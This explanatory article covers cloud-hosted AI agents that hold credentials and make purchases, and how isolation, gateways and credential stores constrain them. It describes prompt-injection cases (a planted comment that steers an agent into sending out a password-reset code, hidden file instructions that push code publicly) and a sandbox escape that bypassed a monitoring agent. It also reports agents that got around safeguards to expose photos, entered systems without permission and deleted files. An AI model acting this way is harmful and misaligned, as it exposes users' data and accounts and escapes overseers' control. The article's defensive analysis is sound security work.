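# AI agents with their own cloud computers, credentials and spending limits

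## What these systems are and how one completes a purchase

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer roughly as a person would. It receives an image or a text version of the screen, chooses a click, a keystroke or a command, and uses the result to choose its next action. Since 2025, companies have offered agents that run on a computer in a data centre instead of on the customer's laptop. Since the summer of 2026, they have sold these agents to a mass market, and the agents can now sign in to the customer's accounts and pay for things. Someone who is out of printer ink can describe the cartridge in a chat window, close the laptop, and confirm the total on a phone when the agent reaches the checkout.

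These agents work in a loop. A program takes a screenshot of a browser window and sends it to the model, together with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a line of text. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the task is finished or a person has to step in. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI explained that an agent that uses the same buttons and menus as people can act on the web without a custom integration for each site. Later products add other ways to act. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent also had a text-only browser and a terminal for typed commands (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). xAI's *Use the computer and apps* recommends connecting directly to services such as Gmail or Slack instead of using the browser, because clicking through a website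 is less reliable.

### The products

OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It has since withdrawn both, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which it launched in July 2026 with *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's xAI, entered an early beta around 11 August 2026, according to techAU's *xAI’s Grok Bot can now spend your money!*. It left beta in November, as Copes notes in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*. xAI includes it in several paid subscriptions to X and to the coding service Cursor.

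Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, initially only for adults in the United States, as SecurityWeek reported in *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. The Indian Express cites an estimate of about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. OpenAI's Dots followed on 29 September. At launch, OpenAI limited Dots to its more expensive plans and excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to Europe, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). There is no date yet for access on free accounts, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

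### What a lasting computer, credentials and money add

In 2025, agent products kept a person involved in sensitive steps. OpenAI trained Operator to hand the browser to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs), to ask before submitting an order, and to decline banking transactions. Agents in 2026 handle several of these steps themselves.

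The agent's computer now stays in place between tasks. It is usually a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system and files, but shares physical hardware with others. On a Grok Bot machine, files, sign-ins and browser sessions last from one task to the next, and work continues while the user's laptop is shut. Dots also look for useful work when they have no assignment. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that their connections to the owner's apps are read-only during that time. A mistake may therefore happen with nobody watching, and anything it leaves behind, such as a bad file or an account still signed in, will be there when the next task starts.

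Signing in to a service widens what the agent can reach. The service first establishes who is making a request, which is authentication, and then determines what that party has permission to do. For authentication it asks for a credential, which is anything it accepts as proof of a right to act, such as a password, key or token. After a successful login, most websites stop asking for the password and place a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that marks the visitor as signed in. This signed-in state is called a session. Notebookcheck points out that a session cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. Hiding the password from the model therefore protects the password, but an agent with an open session can still do whatever the session allows. In ChatGPT, the agent's sessions are kept in a cloud browser, separate from the browser on the user's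 device. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a user ends a session by clearing that site's data.

A misunderstanding does more harm when an agent can spend money, because a user can correct a bad draft for free but will lose the price of a bad order or at least have to return it. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* says that an approval controls the proposed action and does not reverse work the Bot has already completed.

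Security engineers call the person or organisation an agent acts for its principal. Delegation means giving the agent part of the principal's authority, and a credential's scope is the set of actions and data it permits. The usual rule for choosing a scope is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task needs. In line with this rule, xAI advises Grok Bot users to connect only the tools a workflow needs, start with read-only tasks, and require approval for purchases and deletions.

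xAI lets a user create many Bots, each with its own job, but they all share one computer and its cookies, files and command-line credentials. A Bot assigned to tidy spreadsheets can therefore use a shop account that another Bot signed in to earlier. This is an example of ambient authority, in which a program has all the rights of the account or machine it uses, whether or not its task requires them. xAI tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary.

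Broad access is a concern even without an attack. Tom's Guide, in *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*, relays a Reuters report on Meta's internal tests of Muse. One employee said the agent got around safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos after being asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. This is a single employee's account of a pre-release version, and Meta told Reuters it had since done enough security work to launch.

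An attacker can exploit an agent through prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a page, message or file as data but follows it as an instruction. The agent's loop makes this possible because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as parts of one input. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. The agent then reads a web page where a malicious comment contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. The attack works only if the agent can both read the mailbox and send data to an address the attacker chooses. Without access to the mailbox, the attack fails even if the comment completely fools the model. Least privilege is therefore useful in practice however good the model becomes at spotting such text.

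### Borrowed accounts and accounts of its own

An agent with its own computer may still borrow its user's accounts, in which case it appears to the service as the user. Or it may have its own account, which someone has set up for it with a separate name and credentials.

Letting an agent borrow a consumer's own accounts is convenient because the shop already has the delivery address and the mailbox already contains the thread that needs a reply. Each of Grok Bot's connected apps acts through an account that the user authorizes and can do only what that account can do. The Slack app posts as the user who connected it, so colleagues see that person's name above a message that a Bot wrote. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse also connects to services a person already uses, and the person chooses how much access it has to each, such as whether it can only read mail or also send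 it. If a service doesn't offer this choice, the agent gets rights designed for a human customer, which are usually far more than one errand requires.

An agent with its own account can be limited to a few rights. The owner can see in the logs which actions were the agent's, and can close the account without locking a person out. But someone has to register the agent with every service, the service has to accept it, and a new account lacks the order history and saved addresses that make purchases easier. Companies have more reason than households to do this. OpenAI has previewed specialist agents for employers, each with its own identity and credentials for a single defined job, and Riley lists procurement and invoice processing among the jobs the company tested internally.

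The consumer products mostly use the user's own credentials. Grok Bot is a partial exception. A user can claim an email address for the Bots, and a Bot can use it to sign up for services and retrieve the verification code once the user agrees. The address belongs to the user's account, and all of that user's Bots share it. According to Engadget, OpenAI has said that email addresses for Dots are coming but has not given a date.

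### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

In a hypothetical example, a Grok Bot user in the United States has connected Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. The user types a request to reorder the black printer cartridge they bought last time, from the same shop, for no more than $40 including delivery. The steps come from xAI's documentation and techAU's account of the shopping feature.

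The model acts first, and it has to work out what the user wants and where to stop. xAI advises users to write explicit boundaries for purchases into the request, as this user has done. At this point, though, the $40 limit exists only in the prompt, so if the model overlooks the delivery charge, nothing yet stops it from going over.

The agent runs in Cursor's cloud, and the app on the user's phone or laptop is only for chat, review and approvals. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* identifies the agent's machine as a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine dedicated to that one user. It keeps the user's browser, files and sessions separate from everyone else's. To make a purchase, the agent opens a browser on this machine, loads the shop's page and begins the loop of screenshots and clicks.

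The agent then has to be logged in to the shop to see the user's order history. If the browser still has a session cookie from an earlier visit, it is already logged in. If not, the agent can use a credential store, a protected store that uses a secret on the agent's behalf without showing it to the model. xAI's Grok Bot first tries a login saved in its own store, called Vault, then a connected password manager such as 1Password, then a form in which the user types the password. Some shops also email a one-time code, which the Bot can read from a connected Gmail or Outlook account. This is convenient, but it lets the agent use both the password and the emailed second factor. If the shop requires a passkey, an approval on another device or a CAPTCHA that the Bot cannot get past, the Bot hands the computer to the user for that step.

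The agent then searches for the cartridge and adds it to the cart. This step is the most exposed to prompt injection, because the agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as product descriptions and customer reviews. A component called Auto Review checks each action before it happens and either allows it or puts an approval card in the chat. It must judge whether the action fits what the user asked for, and text from a web page or an email does not count as a request. Auto Review is itself a model, however, and xAI says it should complement least privilege and explicit approval boundaries, not replace them.

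At checkout, the Bot raises a spend request that shows the merchant, the amount (say, $38.50) and the context. The user reviews the request and approves it in Link, on the web or in the mobile app. The user has to decide whether the merchant, item and total are right. No later step reviews that decision. As techAU remarks, if the user approves a bad cart, the money still leaves the account.

Link creates a virtual card, a card number for this one payment, only after the approval. The Bot types the number into the same fields a human customer would use, so the shop needs no special checkout for AI agents, and the user's real card number stays inside the wallet. For merchants that can take payments directly from software, Link can instead issue a payment token, a restricted substitute for the card.

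To keep the agent from overpaying, Link can restrict the virtual card by merchant, amount and currency. When the shop requests payment, the card's issuer accepts or declines the request before any money moves, a step called card authorization. A charge of $60 on a card with a limit of $38.50 should fail here, even if the model has made an error about the order. A thief who copies the card number cannot use it for a second purchase. But the card's limit is the amount the user approved, not the $40 in the original message. If the Bot had requested $55 and the user had tapped yes without reading, the limit would have been $55. If the bank asks to verify the cardholder, the Bot gives the user control of the computer again.

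The shop emails its receipt to the address on the account, which is the user's own when the Bot shops through the user's account. If that mailbox is connected, the Bot can find the receipt and compare it with the approved total. This check is worth requesting because the approval came before the charge, and the receipt is the first evidence of what the shop actually billed.

Muse follows similar steps using different components. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Muse also checks with the user before a purchase, and Link again supplies a one-time card. Dots can sign in with saved passwords from services such as 1Password, and Plus subscribers in the United States can authorize purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to RTTNews's *OpenAI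 Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

Grok Bot users can also save an ordinary card in Vault, which then fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time. In chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can see the card's number and security code because it has to type them. The user gets no spend request to review in Link, and the card number is not a single-use number with its own spending limit. The $40 limit is therefore only an instruction in the prompt, and the only other safeguards are Auto Review, any rules the user has added to it, and any limit the bank sets on the card. xAI tells users who want to approve every payment not to save the card.

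## The separate machine: what isolation contains and what it does not

One reason to run an agent in a data centre instead of on the user's laptop is to limit damage. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a post by Summer Yue, a Meta employee, who gave an agent access to her email and said it deleted files from her Mac. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers, where a mistake can affect anything they keep there. A cloud machine keeps the laptop out of the agent's reach, but the user has to entrust files and sign-ins to a computer that a company controls.

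An ordinary desktop also gives programs far more access than most tasks use. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in browsers, office software and other desktop applications. An unrestricted machine exposed more than 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, which are requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system), such as to open a file or send data. An agent and a person doing the same tasks each used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

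TClone, a research system, records what an application uses while a person operates it, then limits an agent in that application to the same calls, files and devices. The resulting lists are incomplete because agents also run scripts and automation tools that people don't, and installing software needs access that varies too much for a standard list. The number of files is also a poor measure of risk, because a browsing task may need very few files, but one of them holds the session cookies.

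### Four kinds of boundary

The simplest boundary is a process sandbox. The agent's program runs directly on the host computer, and the operating system refuses some of its requests. A container also gives the program its own filesystem and its own view of the network and of other running programs, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor beneath the virtual machines divides the real hardware among them and gives each one a virtual processor, disk and network card. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the virtual devices removed, so it starts faster and has less code for an attacker to probe.

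| Boundary | Shared with the host | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules do not hide | A gap in the rules, or a flaw in the kernel or in a helper program with more rights |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw, or a setting that exposes the host's files or devices |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and hardware, through a few virtual devices | A flaw in the hypervisor, the hardware or one of those devices |
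| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware, usually through many more virtual devices | The same kinds of flaw, with more device code in which to find one |

Anthropic uses different isolation boundaries for different products, according to an overview that the programmer Simon Willison summarized on his blog (Willison, 2026). Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, uses process sandboxes, and Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine. The Claude.ai website uses gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the agent's programs and the host's kernel.

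A process sandbox uses the fewest resources of these, but by design it usually lets the sandboxed program send messages to broker processes that have more rights, according to Fil-C, a project for making C programs safer. An attacker who has taken over the program can use those messages to try to break into a broker.

Virtual machines have flaws too. For Muse, Meta uses KVM, the part of Linux that lets the kernel act as a hypervisor. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) cites an internal Meta post about "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" before the launch. An escape would let a Muse agent reach the system that runs it, or other users' machines. According to an anonymous Meta source, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary user read sensitive internal databases. Engineers worked nights and weekends on fixes, and the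 same source called some of the new protections "half-baked". Meta now offers $300,000 to anyone who reports a working escape. Moving to microVMs would not remove this risk, because Firecracker, which Grok Bot uses, also relies on KVM.

The boundary can also hold while something around it fails. AI Engineer's guide to sandboxes lists the management plane, the software a provider uses to create and control the machines, among the parts that must work correctly. Muse had such a failure about four months before launch. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that a faulty sign-in check let a researcher read conversations and access tokens on employees' test machines. Meta shut down the affected service and paid the researcher $300,000, although the flaw was not a virtual machine escape.

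### How Muse divides one machine

Meta gives each Muse user a Linux virtual machine split into "two isolated security domains on one box" (Sheasha, 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*). The agent's main program, the user's working files and all the tools the agent runs are in a container. The safety services run outside the container but on the same virtual machine. They include Sentinel, the credential store and a set of models that check requests to the main model and its responses.

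Meta expects hostile text to reach the agent, so it designed the container for an agent that may be under attack. The agent can have administrator rights inside the container, but Linux treats it as an ordinary user outside. The container has its own copy of Debian, a version of Linux, and has no access to the filesystem where Meta keeps the more sensitive data. Meta also blocks some system calls and withholds the rights to inspect other programs' memory or change network settings. If a web page tricks the agent into running a harmful command, the command should not be able to switch Sentinel off.

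When the agent tries to send something out, Sentinel first checks whether an existing policy authorizes it, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta says Sentinel asks the user when it needs permission. The access a user chooses for each connected service, such as read-only email, in effect becomes one of these policies.

TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the security firm NebuSec got from the container to full control of the user's virtual machine. There it could read credentials, alter stored memories and bypass Sentinel, but it did not show a way to reach the host or other users. Meta has since fixed the flaws, according to the article. The container shares a kernel with the services that are supposed to restrain the agent, so a kernel flaw can defeat both at once. The outer boundary gives each user a separate kernel, which limited the demonstrated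 damage to one user, though the damage to that user would have been close to total.

Parts of the product also run outside the virtual machine. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) explains that the browser runs in a separate virtual environment and the AI model runs on other servers, so keeping users apart depends on those systems too. Some Meta employees have worried that users are not kept apart. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, one employee said Muse had sent him two bank balances, though he had never discussed banking with it. Meta replied that many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model. The employees' posts alone cannot show whether Meta is right, because the recipient cannot tell an invented balance from someone else's real one.

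### Controlling what leaves the machine

An isolated machine with an open internet connection can still send out all the data on it. The strictest common rule is default deny, which blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. A list of forbidden sites gives much weaker protection, because an attacker can register a new address that isn't on the list.

A control also needs to fail safely. gilesknap's *Locked-down defences* documents a small sandbox for Claude that blocks the agent from reaching other machines on the local network. If a component needed to enforce this block is missing, Claude does not start. Many programs would run anyway, and the user might not notice that the protection was missing.

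Data can leave the sandbox through an address on the allowlist. Willison summarizes an overview of Anthropic's sandboxes that includes one such case. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which looked harmless but also accepts file uploads. A list of domain names can't prevent this, so the rules also have to cover what the agent does at each address. An allowlist is even harder to write for a shopping agent, because nobody can list in advance every shop a user might want.

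Where a control runs determines who can tamper with it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. In all four, the code that restricted file access had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the agent could also take over the check. Sentinel is better protected because the agent's container cannot normally reach it, but it is still on the user's virtual machine and fails if an attacker gains control of that machine.

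A gateway is a control outside the agent's machine through which all its traffic must pass. Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes one for the company's own microVMs that filters traffic at the hypervisor, where even an administrator inside the microVM has no access to the rules. Software outside the microVM also holds the key for the AI service and adds it to requests as they leave. Meta appears to have strengthened its outer layer too. According to the internal post that Koebler saw, engineers restricted the network addresses and ports that Muse agents and their hosts can reach. These rules could still stop some connections after an attacker disabled Sentinel.

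With ordinary encrypted web traffic, a gateway can check which site the agent contacts but not the contents of the forms it submits, unless the operator also sets the gateway up to decrypt the traffic. Even then, it may not catch a mistaken purchase, because an order for the wrong printer cartridge looks much like an order for the right one.

Network control matters even without an outside attacker. In 2026, test agents from OpenAI and other laboratories reached external systems they had no permission to enter. NVIDIA notes that those agents were running with reduced model safeguards.

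### From image to deletion

A cloud machine starts as an image, a stored copy of a disk with an operating system and programs installed. The provider copies the image, attaches storage for the new user and starts the machine. Every user begins from the same known state, and the provider can fix a flaw for everyone by replacing the image.

Once a machine is running, it begins to differ from its image as the agent downloads files, installs tools and collects cookies. XenoSpectrum reports that Rohan Adwankar examined his own Muse machine and found two virtual processors, 7.7 GiB of memory and about 100 GB of lasting storage, which is comparable to a modest laptop. Meta does not guarantee these figures. During a system update, Adwankar saw Meta replace the virtual machine and attach the old storage to the new one, so the lasting part of a user's "own computer" is mostly its data.

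Replacing the machine this way removes malicious changes to the system files but keeps anything harmful in the user's storage. A script that an attacker hid among the working files will still be there after the update, and so will a false memory, such as a wrong delivery address that the agent has learned as the user's. Disposable machines avoid this by starting every task from the clean image, but the user then has to sign in to each service again and loses the files and memories that make a personal agent useful. A provider can compromise by saving only selected data, but someone has to decide which data to trust.

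A snapshot records a machine's state at one moment. It always includes the disk and can include the memory, so that open programs resume where they were. The provider can restore the machine to that state, but the snapshot has to predate the damage. People often discover intrusions late, so they may need an old snapshot. Restoring one also removes good work done since then and may bring back an app connection that the user deliberately removed.

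When the machine is deleted, the provider also has to delete its snapshots and backups. Otherwise the cookies and documents in them remain in storage.

### Copying a live desktop, and what it cannot undo

Snapshots would be more useful if an agent could take one before every risky step, or try several approaches and keep the best. Ordinary tools are too slow for this. Huang and colleagues designed TClone to make it practical by forking a live desktop, which creates a second running copy that can change independently of the original.

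TClone briefly freezes the desktop's container and records its running programs, open files and the relationships between them. It then rebuilds the same programs in a new container. The two desktops share memory pages, and the kernel makes a private copy of a page only when one of them changes it. This technique, called copy-on-write, saves time because most pages never change. TClone treats files in a similar way. The software that draws the screen is also inside the container, so each copy has its own windows, cursor and clipboard. A background process writes a permanent snapshot to disk while both desktops keep running.

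The team compared TClone with KVM and with CRIU, a tool that saves a group of running programs to disk and restores them. TClone forked desktops up to 4.9 times faster than KVM and up to 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks, including the AI model's response time, finished up to 1.9 times faster than with KVM and up to 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. With 16 copies running at once, TClone took about 10 seconds to make a copy, while CRIU took more than 50. The developers took these measurements themselves on a single desktop PC with 32 GB of memory, and results in a data centre may differ.

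The speed comes partly from using containers, which share a kernel. KVM virtual machines are slower but put a stronger boundary around each copy. A provider could combine the two by giving each user a virtual machine and forking containers inside it. A failed attempt would then stay separate from the user's main desktop, and an attacker who escaped a container through the kernel would still be confined to that user's virtual machine.

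If an agent overwrites a spreadsheet, restoring an earlier snapshot of its machine brings back the old version. If the agent emails the spreadsheet to the wrong person, a copy is stored on a mail server outside the snapshot. Restoring the machine removes at most the local record of the message, and the recipient can still read it. Restoring the machine doesn't reverse a payment either, because the shop, the card issuer and the bank keep their own records. To reverse the payment, the user has to cancel the order or ask for a refund, and the other party has to agree.

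Restoring a snapshot taken before the order can even cause a second purchase, because the restored agent may have no record of buying the cartridge. A restored agent should therefore check the shop's order history before it continues.

Forking creates a similar risk, since two copies with the same cookies could each place an order. When TClone forks a desktop, it closes connections to outside servers, and each copy has to reconnect. The copies therefore cannot share a connection, but both can still sign in. TClone cannot roll back emails or payments. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting each copy's network access, holding back outside actions until the system has chosen one copy, or asking a person to approve those actions.

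### Who can look inside

A virtual machine protects the host from the agent but does little to protect the agent's data from the host. Red Hat explains that ordinary virtual machines separate customers' workloads from one another but cannot shield them from the hypervisor, administrators or people with access to the hardware. A consumer agent's data may include a person's mailbox and health records.

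Muse users currently depend on company policy, not encryption, to restrict Meta employees' access to their machines, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*. A policy can deter employees and give Meta grounds to punish them, but the company could change it, and a court might order access despite it. Some user data also leaves the machine in normal operation. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that a setting that lets the company use interactions to improve its AI is on by default, though users can turn it off. Meta says it removes names and email addresses from this material and excludes interactions that contain private messages.

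At launch, Meta (2026) promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, for "later this year". It would encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Confidential virtual machines depend on special processor features. According to Red Hat, the processor keeps the machine's memory encrypted while programs use it and manages the keys itself, so the hypervisor cannot simply read the contents. Meta is developing its version with Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal. WIRED reports that Meta plans regular outside audits and will publish the compiled software and a log so that users can check what they are connecting to.

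Meta has published plans for a confidential VM but does not appear to have released it by November 2026. That month, *Muse Is Now Available in Australia* (2026) still described the product as running on Muse Secure VM, the version from the September launch, and the UK announcement did not mention a confidential version. For now, users have only the policy to rely on.

Encryption will not stop every leak, even when it arrives. NVIDIA FLARE, a project for training AI models across several organizations, warns that a confidential virtual machine does not help once an attacker gets inside it or data leaves over the network. An agent that follows a malicious instruction is already inside the machine and works with decrypted data. Since Muse's model runs on other servers, the text it processes will also need protection there.

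### The accounts beyond the machine

Isolation protects the host and other users from the agent, but it does not protect the accounts the agent is signed in to. If a malicious page causes an agent to order ten cartridges, the agent can place the order without escaping its machine, because the shop receives a normal request from a signed-in customer. An allowlist will not block the order if the shop is on it.

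Private data can also enter the machine through the user's phone. In the Reuters report in The Straits Times, a Meta employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she had not knowingly given it access to that app. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta says Muse can reach other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant. Whether the permission was on by default or explicitly granted, the separate virtual machine did not keep the information from the agent, because it came through the phone.

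Meta offers a reset that deletes all of a user's Muse data, but a stolen password or session cookie may still work elsewhere. A user who suspects an attack therefore also needs to change passwords, end open sessions at each connected service, and check those services for messages and orders the agent has already sent.

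## Signing in without showing the model a password

How much a user has to clean up after an attack depends partly on how the agent signed in. If the agent had the password, a thief may now be able to use it from any computer. If the agent only had a browser that was already signed in, the thief may have less, though often not much less.

### A password in the prompt

The simplest way for a user to sign an agent in is to type the password into the chat. The model reads it as ordinary text and types it into the login form. The password is then also in the conversation history on the AI company's servers, and anyone who obtains it can use it until the user changes it. A malicious page can get the model to type the password into an attacker's form. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into a conversation.

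A secret can be just as exposed outside the chat. Developers often put access keys in a file or setting on the agent's machine, where the agent can read them with one command. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call this "authorization by exposure", because the agent gets permission to do one thing by receiving a secret that also allows other actions. In their example, a coding agent holds a key for GitHub, a site that stores code, and hidden instructions in a file make the agent push code to a public page. They cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. It found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%.

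### A person takes over the browser

In OpenAI's Operator, the user took over the browser at the login page and typed the password into the website's own form. The model doesn't need the password, but the keystrokes still travel through the AI company's systems to the remote browser, so the user has to trust the company not to record them. Afterwards the browser has a session cookie. According to Meta, Muse also saves passwords that people type into its browser themselves, keeping them in its credential store so the agent can reuse them.

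Phishing, which means tricking people into giving their password to a fake site, is harder to spot with this method. Someone shopping without an agent usually types the shop's address or uses a bookmark. With this method, the agent chooses the page, perhaps from a link in an email, and the user sees the login form inside an app they trust.

OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT Work on 25 August 2026. In July, it had described a cloud browser that accepted no credentials and stopped the task at any login page. Now the agent pauses there, and a second model checks the sign-in request and the destination of the user's details for signs of phishing. The user then gets a separate sign-in form with the website's address and a preview of the page, and can inspect the live site before typing anything. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, and the user also enters any security code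 the site requires. OpenAI said that the model never sees the username or password and that ChatGPT does not store them. At launch, OpenAI offered the feature to Plus and Pro subscribers and said it works with password managers.

The second model is a useful check, but an attacker can design a page to fool it, just as they can with the agent. OpenAI's help page gives no detection rate and warns that the safeguards do not eliminate every risk. A user gets better evidence by reading the address on the form.

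MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a test of the feature one day after its launch. The reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, signing in worked for a site with a simple username and password, and for Apple's affiliate dashboard after the reviewer took over and solved several CAPTCHAs. Both sessions were then also available from the Mac, because they belong to the cloud browser. Someone who breaks into the user's ChatGPT account could probably use them as well.

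An agent can also skip the login by working in the user's own browser. OpenAI has a Chrome extension that uses the browser's existing cookies and signed-in sessions. With this setup, the agent could reach every account the user is signed in to, whereas the cloud browser starts signed in to none.

### A credential store that fills in the form

The password manager 1Password has published a detailed description of how it signs Anthropic's Claude in to websites. This product runs on the user's own Mac, but an agent on a cloud computer needs the same protection at the login page.

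The agent asks 1Password for access to a site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats the request as unverified and uses it only to find matching logins. The user sees the request in 1Password's own app and either chooses which login to release or refuses. If the user approves, 1Password sends the encrypted login to its browser extension, which keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk.

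The password is most exposed while it is on the page, because an agent reading the page then could copy it. The agent therefore stops reading while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If the submission fails, 1Password empties the fields before the agent reads the page again. The agent sees the login's title, the username, the saved websites and whether the attempt succeeded, but not the password.

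1Password fills in a login only on a website saved with that login, so it won't enter the password on a fake shop at another address, however convincing the shop looks. This is a firmer defence against phishing than a model's judgement. It does not protect against a malicious script on the real site, which can copy the password during the login, as it could from a human customer. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts.

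Meta says Muse can likewise use a password from its credential store for an authorized action without the model seeing it. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, the agent works with surrogate tokens instead of the real secrets. But the passwords stay in the store between tasks, so a break-in like the one NebuSec demonstrated could expose them at any time.

If a user connects their email, Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in it. Many services let anyone who can read a user's email choose a new password, so an agent that can request a reset and open the link could get into an account without the old password. An attacker who controls the agent could do the same. Grok Bot, by contrast, can read emailed codes.

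Meta does not explain in its announcement how Muse ignores these messages. If a malicious email fooled the model, an instruction to ignore them might fail, but a filter that removes them before the model reads the mailbox would still work.

### A placeholder that a gateway replaces

When a person or a credential store fills in a form, the password passes through the agent's browser. A gateway can keep the password out of the agent's environment, as Chainguard's gateway does with the key for the AI service. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, or nothing, where the secret belongs, and the gateway adds the real secret as it forwards the request.

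Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a gateway of this kind. In one Cloudflare example, a few lines of code outside the sandbox intercept every request to GitHub, add a secret to it and send it on. The same code can record, change or cancel requests.

The secret reaches only the gateway and the service, so an attacker who searches the agent's machine will not find it. Anthropic likewise says that credentials that never enter its sandboxes cannot be leaked from them by a user, the model or an attacker.

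The agent can still misuse a secret it cannot see. If the gateway adds the key to every request to GitHub, a deceived agent can delete a GitHub project unless the rules also restrict what each request can do. The service's reply may also contain something valuable, such as a newly created key, and the gateway passes it to the agent unless a rule prevents it.

The gateway must also be the agent's only outbound connection. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* warns that an agent with a general internet connection can carry its own key or fetch one elsewhere. It can then contact the service directly, without the gateway recording the request.

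This method works well for services that programs contact directly, with a key in each request, but less well for shopping websites. The gateway would have to decrypt the traffic and put the password into the right field of the login form. The shop would then reply with a session cookie, and unless the gateway withheld the cookie too, the agent would be signed in just as it would be after an ordinary login.

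### The session that remains

Even when the password stays hidden, the agent can do everything the open session allows. Hiding the password still helps, because a thief who had it could start new sessions from other computers and try it on other sites. 1Password says its guarantees cover how it stores and fills in credentials, not how the agent behaves after signing in.

Each website sets how long its sessions last. A bank may end one after a few minutes without activity, while a shop may keep one open for months to make the next purchase easier. ChatGPT keeps a session for later tasks until the session expires, and OpenAI does not give a typical length. 1Password discards a released login when the task ends, or after nine hours at the latest, but discarding the login does not close the session on the website.

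Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the ChatGPT session is on a computer at OpenAI. Signing out on a laptop will therefore usually leave it open. After a task, it is a good habit to clear only that site's data in ChatGPT's settings, which leaves the other sessions in place for tasks that need them.

However, clearing deletes only the cloud browser's copy of the cookie. As with a reset of Muse, a stolen copy may keep working until the session expires or the user ends it on the website, where many services list open sessions.

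Some websites ask for the password again before a sensitive action, such as changing the account's email address. This stops an agent that has a session but no password, but it may not stop one whose credential store can fill in the password again. With 1Password, an approved login stays available to the agent until its 1Password session ends, so the user may not be asked to approve again when the same site shows another login form. The check is reliable only if the user has to respond each time.

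Two-factor login has a similar limit. The second factor, such as a code from a phone, keeps out someone who has stolen only the password, but after login the session cookie usually gives access without either factor. During login, the added protection depends on who supplies the second factor. In ChatGPT, the user types the code. 1Password can fill in one-time codes saved with a login, so one approval can release both the password and the code.

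### Authorizing one operation at a time

Yu and colleagues propose a way to let an agent use a secret without getting anything it could reuse. They define reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service by holding a credential or anything derived from it that the service accepts. Passwords and session cookies both give an agent reusable authority.

Yu and colleagues compared existing approaches using public documentation. They found that two systems, Aegis and IronClaw, hide credentials from the agent, but that neither ties the user's consent to one specific operation. They designed their own Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) to do both, so the comparison naturally favours it.

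In SUDP, the agent proposes an operation, the user authorizes it, and a separate component called the custodian holds and uses the secret. The user first registers a passkey with the custodian. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays in the user's phone or other device and signs only after the user confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The custodian encrypts the user's secrets and can decrypt them only with a value derived from the passkey. It does not store that value, so a thief who copies its disk cannot read the secrets.

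Each operation then takes four steps:

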